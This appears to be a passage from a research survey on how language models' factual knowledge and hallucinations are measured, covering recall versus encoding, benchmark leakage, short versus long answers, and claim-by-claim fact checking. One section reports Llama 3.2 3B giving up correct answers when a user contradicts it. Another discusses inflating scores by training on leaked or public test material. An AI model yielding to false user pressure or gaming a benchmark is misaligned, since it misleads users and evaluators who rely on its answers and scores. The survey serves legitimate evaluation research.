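Recall was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that strong models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

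A count of errors understates how much rarity affects encoding. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, a ratio of eleven to one. The ratio for recall failures is only about 2.4 to one. The encoding gap looks small in percentage points because the model encoded nearly all the facts in both groups.

Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. In the multiple-choice versions the difference disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better in reverse. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stored the link in both directions but can't always produce it. But multiple choice can make reverse questions easier for other reasons. One question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed "with three guys from Friends Again", and "Friends Again" is among the four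 options, so a model can rule it out from the question alone.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without thinking, and 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

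This is surprising, because none of the questions needs several steps of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the text a model writes before answering supplies cues, much as a person may remember a name by thinking about where they heard it. The models trained to think gave the correct answer more consistently. More varied guessing would not explain this, although it could have made one of eight guesses more likely to be right. The larger Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent.

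A closed-book score depends on whether the model was allowed to think. GPT-5 recalled 62% of the facts without thinking and up to 84% with thinking, a larger gap than the one between many models on a leaderboard.

### What "encoded" establishes

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rules. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. Suppose it had an 80% chance of passing each of the six, independently of the others. It would encode 96% of the facts and know 41%, even though all six were equally hard. Results for the same fact are related, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction.

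Leaving out the reverse questions gives a fairer comparison with an ordinary closed-book test. Without thinking, GPT-5 then failed on 17% of its encoded facts, about half the share under the full rule. The model could still state a substantial number of facts in one setting but not in another.

A model might also pass an encoding task by guessing, since the passages average 116 words and contain many clues. A language model removed answers that seemed easy to guess from the text, but a stronger model may be able to guess some of the answers that remain. Running the same tasks on passages about events after a model's training data end would help check this, because any success would have to come from guessing.

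Even without guessing, the results don't prove that storage and recall are separate stages. A model may have learned a fact weakly, so that it can produce the fact after a hundred words of familiar text but not in response to a bare question. Thinking would then help by restoring some of the missing context. If the model had learned a fact even more weakly, it would fail the encoding tasks for that fact, and thinking would be less likely to recover it. This explanation fits the results as well as separate stages do. It is therefore safest to use "encoded" to describe behaviour, meaning that the model can produce the fact when given the passage around it.

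A wrong answer to a badly written question can also look like a failure of recall. One WikiProfile question asks who watched *The UFO Incident* on the night Mike Rogers admitted that a job was behind schedule, and the answer key gives "Walton and Rogers". A model might complete the original passage correctly and still fail to answer this question. Such questions seem to be uncommon. When Calderon and colleagues examined 50 facts that three of four leading models had got wrong, they found errors in three.

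The figure of 95% to 98% should not be applied to PreciseWikiQA. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have learned. They took these facts from opening paragraphs, whose contents other texts often repeat. PreciseWikiQA uses a random section of the page, which may contain details that hardly any other text mentions.

### When a model loses an answer it has just given

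Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) give more direct evidence in *Knowledge After Collapse* that a wrong answer need not mean the model lacks the relevant information. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, then contradicted the model for up to four turns. If it accepted a particular false answer, they asked the question again.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, accepted the false answer on 300 of the 313 questions it had previously answered correctly. When asked again in the same conversation, it answered 24 of the 300 correctly. In a new conversation it answered 267 correctly, so it had not lost the facts. The wording of the question also differed between these two conditions, so Dutta and colleagues ran a second comparison on 46 cases, keeping the final question the same. The model answered 16 correctly when the conversation included the full argument,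 and 42 when the earlier conversation contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement.

The size of this effect depends on the model, and in the same comparison the differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant. Closed-book tests normally put each question in a new conversation, so this kind of pressure doesn't explain their results. Still, the experiment shows that the same model, with the same parameters, can give or withhold a fact depending on the text before the question. Dutta and colleagues add that identifying how a model represents the fact internally would require separate evidence, which is equally true for WikiProfile.

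Sometimes a model still has the fact but no longer gives it in a form that the marking program accepts. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B further on medical exam questions, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%. They examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before this training but not after it. In 77% of them, the new reply was too long or in the wrong format for the exact-match marking program. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers. This problem should be smaller in PreciseWikiQA and FACTS Parametric, because their language-model graders would probably have accepted many of the rejected replies.

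### How much the wording matters

Calderon and colleagues found no sign that casual wording made their questions harder or easier overall. They compared the two styles in 104 tests, covering every model with and without thinking, and no difference was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

In contrast, Navarro Carranza (2025) found in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* that two older models of about 7 billion parameters lost accuracy when multiple-choice science questions from a well-known benchmark were reworded. The models may have seen the original questions in training, which would make the original wording easier. WikiProfile's questions were new, so neither wording had that advantage.

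The WikiProfile result also concerns averages. If a new wording makes a model get 50 questions wrong that it had answered correctly, and 50 others right that it had missed, its accuracy stays the same. So wording can explain a particular wrong answer even though it is a poor explanation for a low score across thousands of questions. Someone who wants to know whether a model has one specific fact should ask in several ways, including in reverse, by giving the answer and asking for the subject.

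### Whether the page was in the training data

When Bang and colleagues count a wrong answer on PreciseWikiQA as an extrinsic hallucination, they assume that the training data contained the fact. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition in its experiments and makes the assumption explicit, referring to knowledge that a model is "expected to have encountered during pretraining".

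Outsiders usually can't check whether a model's training data included a particular sentence from Wikipedia. Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models describes the training data as 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 119 languages, drawn from broad categories such as books, multilingual texts and synthetic data. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores the company 0 on disclosing how it acquires its data. Even if a developer confirmed that it used Wikipedia, outsiders would still need to know which version it used and what its filters removed.

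Page views and harmonic centrality, which depends only on links, are indirect evidence of a model's exposure to a page. Both probably tend to be higher for subjects that many texts discuss, so they are reasonable ways to rank pages by likely exposure. Neither can establish that a model was exposed to a page at all, since a page would have the same centrality even if the developer had left Wikipedia out of the training data.

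The encoding tasks provide better evidence. It would be hard for Gemini 3 Pro to encode 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages unless Google had trained it on Wikipedia or on texts that repeat the same facts. A model's failure to encode a fact is much weaker evidence that the fact was missing from its training data. Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85% of the facts, and Gemma 3 27B only 23%. If the two models were trained on the same pages, most of the smaller model's failures were on facts that had been in its training data.

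If the marking is right, a wrong answer shows only that the model's answer differed from the Wikipedia page. Calling it an extrinsic hallucination assumes that the training data contained the fact and that nothing in the data supported the model's answer. A tester could check the first assumption by giving the model the question's source passage, cut off before the answer. If the model completes the passage correctly but gets the bare question wrong, it has probably contradicted something it learned. Checking the second assumption requires searching the training data, which is possible for a few models with a public corpus, such as those in *NanoKnow*.

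If the Wikipedia page changed after the model was trained, an answer that matches the old version is only a factual error, like answering "Tokyo" when asked where the latest Olympics were held.

### Correct answers from leaked questions

A correct answer can be misleading if the model learned it from the test. In a programming test, a memorised solution hides whether the model can program. Closed-book questions are meant to test memory, and a model that learned an answer from a leaked test does know that fact. But the questions are also supposed to be a sample. If a model has memorised the answers to the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, its score no longer indicates how many other facts it knows.

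*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes training on leaked test questions from training on similar ones. To find leaks, the study tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, made it keep writing after its answer, and counted the other test questions that appeared in the output with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 85% of a set of multiple-choice science questions and 96% of a set of programming problems, including a typo in the original. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85 to 69.

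No model reproduced more than 0.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, the closest of the 20 to the tests discussed here. This is somewhat reassuring, but the method counts only verbatim copies, and a model can have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

Rewording a leaked question doesn't solve the problem. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented programming tasks in which the model had to choose one of four values, with no clue in the task to the right one. Singh trained two versions of each model, showing each the correct values for a different half of the tasks. Accuracy was about 25% without this exposure, as expected from guessing, and between 3 and 11 points higher with it. The gain was nearly the same when the tasks were reworded. The size of the gain depends on how Singh trained the models, so it can't be used to correct other scores. But an arbitrary link between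 a task and a value is much like the link between a person and a birthday, so leaked facts probably raise scores on reworded questions too.

The fresh questions in PreciseWikiQA avoid leaks of this sort, but the GoodWiki pages are public and fixed, and each evaluation samples about a ninth of them. A developer could repeat those pages many times in training, or use the published code to generate practice questions. The model would then know these pages better than the rest of Wikipedia. New questions about the same pages would not show this, though questions about pages outside GoodWiki might. Practice questions could also teach a model to answer briefly or to decline at the right moments, which would improve its score without adding to its knowledge.

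Fixed sets are more exposed. One example is Epoch AI's suspicion about Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct and the questions selected by Haas and colleagues. Epoch AI's notice gives no figures and links to the details elsewhere, so it does not show how much of the model's score is in doubt. Alibaba discloses so little about its data that an outsider can't check whether it contains the questions. A practical test would be to write a few hundred new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model had memorised the old questions, its accuracy should fall much further on the new ones than that of other models with similar scores.

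## Whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers

People often ask chatbots for explanations or summaries, which can run to several paragraphs. A model that gives the right dates for the First Punic War when asked only for them may still get them wrong in a long account of the Punic Wars. To measure how often this happens, a tester has to ask the same model for the same facts both ways.

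*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares models' short and long answers to the same questions, using a test called SLAQ. The test draws on 600 English Wikipedia articles in 15 categories, half among the most viewed pages and half among the least viewed. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions about each article and one long request that lists all five. The researchers checked all 3,600 items by hand and corrected 77 that made no sense without the article.

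Their sample entry is about the Punic Wars. The short questions ask when the First Punic War took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian general of the Second Punic War was, and what he famously crossed Italy with. The long request tells the model to discuss the wars by covering these five points in order. (The answer key gives the length of the wars as 43 years, which counts only the years of fighting. From the start of the first war to the end of the third is 118 years, so this question has two defensible answers.)

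Sixteen models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered all the questions in both formats. Most got 30% to 50% of the facts right in either format. All but the two smallest did better on the short questions.

### Why agreement looks better than it is

Let *S*ₖ be 1 if the model's short answer for fact *k* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *L*ₖ be the same for the long answer. With *N* facts, the measures are:

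- Short accuracy = Σ*S*ₖ / *N*
- Long accuracy = Σ*L*ₖ / *N*
- Alignment = the share of facts for which *S*ₖ = *L*ₖ
- Signed alignment = Σ*A*ₖ / *N*, where *A*ₖ is 1 if both answers are correct, −1 if both are wrong, and 0 if they differ

Alignment was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model. But two wrong answers count as agreement even if they differ, so a model that got every fact wrong both times would have an alignment of 100%.

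Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 facts right in short answers and 39 right in long ones, with an alignment of 76%. These numbers are typical of SLAQ, and they determine the rest:

| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the short answer | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong in the short answer | 9 | 46 |

Most of the agreement comes from the 46 facts that the model got wrong in both formats. Of the 45 facts it got right when asked about them one at a time, it got only 30, or two thirds, right in the long answer. Even if accuracy in one format were unrelated to accuracy in the other, the two would still agree on 51% of the facts.

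Signed alignment is supposed to fix this problem. It ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take the negative values as their most critical finding. But signed alignment always equals short accuracy plus long accuracy minus 1 (*A*ₖ = *S*ₖ + *L*ₖ − 1). It is therefore negative whenever the two accuracies average less than 50%, and it does not show whether the same facts were right in both formats. The share of correct short answers that stay correct in the long answer would be more useful.

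Some of the disagreement also comes from grading errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short ones and 94.8% of the long ones. If its errors in the two formats were independent, about 12% of facts would look misaligned even for a perfectly consistent model, and an observed alignment of 76% would correspond to a true alignment of about 85%.

### Position and runs

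In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model.

The later questions may have been harder. The model that wrote the questions also set their order, and it could easily have started with the most prominent fact in the article. The published breakdown by position covers only the long answers, so it doesn't show how accurate the answers to the fifth questions were when each was asked alone. The first facts do look easier, because their accuracy of 51.3% in long answers is above the usual range for short answers, even though short answers were generally more accurate. Shuffling the five requests would show whether difficulty explains the fall. Part of the fall could also be omission, because the prompt asked for concise answers and the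 grader marked a fact wrong if the answer left it out.

Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong ones, accuracy fell from 45% to 24%. These runs are weak evidence that one mistake leads to another, because SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure pages, and a mixture of easy and hard topics would produce the same pattern. For example, a model might know 60% of the facts about half of the topics and 20% about the other half, with no answer affecting the next. Four correct answers in a row would then almost always mean that the topic is an easy one, and the next answer would be right 60% of the time. After three wrong answers, the topic would probably be a hard one, and the next answer would be right 24% of the time.

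### When the model chooses what to say

A SLAQ request still specifies which facts the model must give. A request for a biography leaves that choice to the model, which can include facts it has learned and omit the rest. The wording of a SLAQ request can also hint at an answer. In the Punic Wars example, the phrase "Carthaginian general" appears just after the question of which two powers fought.

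In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, changing only the requested length. They measured factual precision, the share of claims in an answer that Wikipedia or a web search supported. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500 in the biographies, and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the descriptions.

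The researchers tested three explanations for the decline, using the biographies.

If errors propagate, a false claim should make later claims less reliable. They marked each claim in a biography as 0 if supported and 1 if not, and calculated how strongly each mark was related to the mark *k* places later:

*r*ₖ = Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²

Here *x̄* is the average for that biography. Subtracting it removes most of the effect of some people being harder to write about than others. The SLAQ analysis of runs doesn't correct for this effect. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

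The researchers also planted an error in the first sentence of the biographies and had the model continue from there. In GPT-4o's biography of Harrison Ford, for example, they changed his birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. Across all the biographies, the planted errors lowered the precision of the second sentence from 92.0% to 91.5%, while precision over everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that a wrong detail at the start need not make the rest less accurate. However, a birth date has little bearing on a film career, and a false profession might cause more errors.

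The next explanation tested was that models become less accurate as the preceding text grows. GPT-4o wrote a 200-word section on each person's career, following a section of about 100 to 450 words on another topic. The precision of the career section stayed between 92.3% and 92.8%, however long the earlier section was.

The remaining explanation was what Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion, in which a model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to fill the space with less reliable ones. They compared 400 words on a single topic, such as a person's early life, with 400 words split between two topics. Each topic received the same total number of words either way. Splitting the answer raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. Both kinds of answer were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference.

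One of their examples fits this explanation badly. In a 100-word biography, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru served as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly dated his elevation to 2009. The model changed a date it had already given in the shorter answer, so it hadn't run out of facts. SLAQ tests for this kind of inconsistency.

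In both studies, accuracy falls later in an answer or as an answer gets longer, but the studies differ on the cause. A model can't choose its facts in SLAQ, so running out of reliable ones doesn't explain the fall there. In the biographies, GPT-4o's steady accuracy in career sections is evidence against the idea that writing more lowers accuracy in general. The fall is about 21 points in SLAQ and four in the biographies, though harder late questions, omissions and weaker models could account for much of that difference.

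### Larger models and spreading errors

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes a stronger case that errors spread. It analyses long answers from 11 open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 family, on one set of prompts, the error rate at the start of an answer fell from 63.0% for the smallest model to 11.1% for the largest, but the relative increase in errors from start to end grew from 14% to 153%.

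Each larger Qwen3 model was more accurate than the next smaller one at both the start and the end of an answer. His figures imply that by the end, the smallest model was wrong about 72% of the time and the largest about 28%. He concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but only their decline relative to a much better start got worse with size.

Chakrabarti also found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, 1.08 times as likely in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter one. To control for the difficulty of the topic, he used only answers that contained both kinds of claim. This control is partial, because an answer with one unsupported claim out of 20 and an answer with 19 would both qualify.

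These ratios are consistent with the weak correlation in GPT-4o's biographies, which is on a different scale. If 9% of claims are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is wrong about 18% of the time after a wrong one and 8% after a correct one. That ratio is more than two, larger than any of Chakrabarti's. In both studies, then, a claim is more likely to be wrong after a wrong one, but it is still unclear whether one error causes the next and whether the effect builds up.

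To test whether errors spread through an answer, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust a weaker model's choice of words at points where the two disagreed widely. This removed between 35% and 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. But the adjustment depends on how the stronger model scores each possible word, so it may have worked partly by supplying knowledge the weaker model lacked. Planting an error and observing what follows is a cleaner test.

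Nobody appears to have published a SLAQ-style comparison for the leading models of 2026, and the result is hard to predict. The strongest models can now answer most SLAQ-like questions correctly, so less of the agreement between short and long answers would come from cases where both are wrong. In the WikiProfile experiments, models often completed a passage with a fact that they could not recall from a bare question, so the surrounding text in a long answer might sometimes help a model recall a fact.

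### Two rankings of the same models

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues ran the same 13 models on PreciseWikiQA, a test of short questions, and LongWiki, a test of long answers. LongWiki has 250 prompts, and its precision score is the average share of a reply's claims that Wikipedia supports. The two tests cover different facts, so the results can show only whether models that do well on one also do well on the other. The table ranks the models by the share of attempted short questions they got wrong and by their precision in long answers.

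| Model | Short: wrong when attempted (rank) | Short: refused | Long: precision (rank) | Long: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 26.8% (1) | 57% | 56.9% (4) | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.3% (2) | 52% | 53.7% (5) | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% (3) | 4% | 71.0% (1) | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% (4) | 83% | 45.4% (10) | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.2% (5) | 20% | 52.4% (7) | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.3% (6) | 64% | 65.2% (2) | 9% |
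| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.2% (7) | 57% | 57.0% (3) | 7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.3% (8) | 19% | 51.6% (8) | 2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 75.5% (9) | 1% | 38.1% (13) | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.0% (10) | 23% | 48.6% (9) | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.1% (11) | 16% | 52.8% (6) | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% (12) | 8% | 39.5% (12) | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2% (13) | 14% | 44.5% (11) | 1% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the formula is

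ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 140, so ρ = 1 − 840/2,184, or about 0.62. A short-question score therefore carries some information about long answers. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so it isn't clear how much.

Llama-3.1-405B ranks first on short questions but only fourth on long answers, where it is practically tied with Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o rises from third to first, 14 points ahead of Llama-3.1-405B. Choosing between these two models by their short-question error rates would therefore mean picking the one with less accurate long answers.

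Refusals probably explain part of this. Llama-3.1-8B attempted only 17% of the short questions, presumably those it was most likely to answer correctly, but 77% of the long prompts, and it fell from fourth place to tenth. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, though, because the correlation is no higher, at about 0.55, among the eight models that refused fewer than a quarter of the short questions. Mistral Nemo refused almost nothing in either test and still fell from ninth to last.

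Refusals may also distort the long-answer scores. Bang and colleagues state that they averaged LongWiki's metrics over all prompts. If they counted refused prompts as zero, the scores understate the precision of the cautious models, and correcting for this would raise the correlation to about 0.76.

The two tests also use different pages, as LongWiki draws on only the five easiest of PreciseWikiQA's ten difficulty bins. Bang and colleagues left out the obscure pages because models would have refused too many of the prompts. Their omission favours GPT-4o, which had more trouble with obscure pages than Llama-3.1-405B did. Comparing LongWiki with only the short questions from the same five bins would be fairer.

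A model can also raise its precision by writing less. Claude 3 Haiku ranked second for precision but second from last for the number of supported claims, with credit capped at 32 per answer. When Bang and colleagues combined the two measures, Haiku dropped to fifth and Llama-3.1-405B rose to second. The correlation between short-question scores and precision also depends on which short score is used, and falls to 0.49 when the models are ranked by accuracy on all the short questions.

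### Detectors trained on one format

Researchers have also tried to detect false statements from the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. If errors produced the same patterns in these numbers in short and long answers, a detector trained on short answers should work equally well on long ones.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. Their detectors, called linear probes, convert a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers at each word or part of a word into a probability that the model is making something up. They trained some probes on short answers to TriviaQA questions and others on long answers in which a Claude model with web search had labelled names, dates and other details as supported or not.

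The performance measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen false detail higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

On long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short training examples did not close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower than those trained on short ones. The signs of error that probes learned from long answers therefore carried over fairly well to short answers, while probes trained on short answers missed more of the errors in long text.

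Semantic entropy, a method that needs no training, shows a similar drop. It compares several answers that a model gives to the same question and treats differences in meaning as a sign of uncertainty. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUC was 0.91 for the short answers and 0.72 for the long ones. A possible reason is that a model appears less uncertain about an error when it follows a related one. In the Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for a false claim that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run.

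The long answers were also harder to label. A human annotator agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50 labels, and mistakes in the labels limit the AUC any detector can reach. That may explain some of the drop in semantic entropy's AUC. It doesn't explain the 0.10 gap between the two sets of probes, since both were evaluated on the same test.

### Training that changes both formats

Training that improves a model's short answers may also improve its long ones. Two studies from 2025 measured both, and in each the model improved mainly by leaving out what it hadn't learned.

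Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded a model only when nothing in its reply contradicted documents from the web. For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of short questions it answered wrongly fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

On PopQA, a set of short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. When the researchers made it guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned almost no new facts. Its biographies changed similarly. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6.

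A closed-book test that forces a guess would have missed this improvement. For this model at least, the tendency to abstain when unsure changed in both short and long answers, while factual knowledge stayed the same.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on both formats together. Their results for one version of Qwen3-4B were:

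| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: correct | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 70.6% | 13.0% |
| Biographies: correct claims | 28.7% | 75.7% |
| Biographies: claims per answer | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Other long answers: correct claims | 89.9% | 97.3% |
| Other long answers: claims per answer | 22.6 | 14.7 |

The trained Qwen models also declined about 30% of the biography prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution that the models learned from short questions and carried over to long answers. But their reward for long answers could also have caused it, because it required every claim to be correct, and a reply with no claims meets that requirement. Training one model only on short questions and another only on long answers would show which was responsible. Not all of the gain came from caution, since accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

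Zhang and colleagues, who built FactualBench, came closer to isolating the effect of question format. They trained two models only on short encyclopedia questions, rewarding the models' own correct answers over their wrong ones. Both models improved on all seven benchmarks in the study, which included tests of writing and general helpfulness. Three earlier methods that trained on open-ended questions were less effective on short questions. Qwen2-7B answered 56.3% of the FactualBench questions correctly before training, 58.8% after training on short questions, and between 53.3% and 56.2% after each of the earlier methods.

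These methods differed in more than question format, so the format may not have caused the difference. None of the seven benchmarks checks the individual claims in a long answer. Judges may rate a reply as more helpful even when it contains as many false dates as before.

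## Checking the claims in open-ended text

A tester has to check the claims in a long answer one by one to find the false dates. No answer key exists, because the question leaves open which facts the answer will include. One model's answer about Mary I of England might cover her childhood and another's her religious policy, and both could be good.

A sentence usually contains too many claims to mark as simply right or wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't. It therefore splits text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information.

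Even a reply with no false claims can be a bad answer. In one example, a model's biography of Mary I of England says that she lost her place in the line of succession when her father annulled his marriage, and that her half-brother became king in 1547. It leaves out how she regained her place and became queen.

### One paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose a model writes this about the Instant Replay Game:

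> The Packers beat the Bears 14–13 in Chicago on November 5, 1989. Don Majkowski threw the winning touchdown pass to Sterling Sharpe, which an official ruled illegal. The decision outraged Bears fans, and the league soon abandoned video review.

A checker first extracts the claims, then looks for evidence on each and gives a verdict.

| Claim | Verdict | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| The Packers beat the Bears 14–13 on November 5, 1989 | Supported | Are the score and the date one claim or two? |
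| The game took place in Chicago | False (it was in Green Bay) | Nowhere |
| Majkowski threw the winning pass to Sharpe | Supported | Are the thrower and the catcher one claim or two? |
| An official ruled the pass illegal | Supported | Does it matter that a video review reversed the ruling? |
| The decision outraged Bears fans | Unclear | Which decision, and what would count as evidence of outrage? |
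| The league soon abandoned video review | Unclear | The league dropped it in 1992. Is that "soon"? |

Three of the six claims are clearly right, so the paragraph scores between 50% and 83%, depending on the two unclear ones. A checker who splits the first and third claims into two each gets eight claims and a score between 63% and 88%.

The fifth claim is awkward because the only decision in the paragraph is the official's ruling, which favoured the Bears. Taken literally, the claim is almost certainly false. An extractor that knows the story might assume that the text refers to the reversal and correct it, without flagging the change, before anyone checks it.

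The paragraph also misleads by mentioning the fans' anger next to the end of video review, which suggests that this game caused video review to end. No verdict on the six claims can reveal this problem, because none of them includes that suggestion.

### From biographies to other topics

Min and colleagues chose biographies to keep such problems rare. They asked three systems about 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each reply, and other annotators checked the claims against English Wikipedia. The score for a reply is

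*f* = supported claims / all claims

and a system's FActScore is the average of *f* over the replies in which it did not decline to answer. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%.

The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies come fairly close to meeting the first assumption. When two annotators checked the same claims, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the system.

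An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13 of them. Another seven were mostly things the page should have mentioned if they were true, such as the actor Kang Ji-hwan's donations to charity. Five were subjective, and three were annotation errors.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions of the check. They report an error of less than 2 percentage points when the best version is chosen for each of the three systems, but every version was off by at least 6.8 points for at least one system.

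Averaging only over the replies a model gives also favours cautious models. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, asked 15 models about 7,917 things that chatbot users had mentioned. About half had no Wikipedia page, so the evidence came from the wider web. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest average, with 93.4% of its claims supported, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4o, but Haiku declined more than a quarter of the requests. GPT-4o scored higher under a stricter rule, which gave a point only if every claim was right and nothing for a refusal.

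In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google extended the method to other topics. Their prompt set, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and their program, SAFE, checks the claims in the replies using Google Search. SAFE also rewrites claims so that they make sense on their own and drops those that seem irrelevant.

*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) criticised how SAFE extracts claims. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, starting with the claim that Longwood House is a place. Trivial claims like this raise a model's score too easily. SAFE also extracted opinions that nobody could verify, which can unfairly lower a model's score. Annotators who compared the two methods' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues saved time and money by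 leaving out its relevance check, which is meant to remove unsuitable claims.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It enters each claim into Google and compares it with up to ten search results. When people did this comparison for 320 claims, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues labeled both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". Only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims (6%) conflicted with the evidence, so a text with a low VeriScore may contain few proven errors.

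Many inconclusive claims are about how two facts are connected. One example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a great martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without establishing that the victory strengthened it. Splitting the claim further would lose the connection, which is the part that is hard to check. Such claims are common in explanations, which is one reason a method designed for biographies works less well there.

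VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a study of how to make long answers more accurate, uses it as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### LongWiki

LongWiki, the long-answer test in HalluLens, adapts VeriScore to Wikipedia. A language model writes and checks the prompts in much the same way as the questions in PreciseWikiQA, but Bang and colleagues discard a prompt if the model's draft answer has fewer than four sentences. They keep 250 prompts, 50 from each of the five easiest difficulty bins.

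The tested model's reply then goes through four steps:
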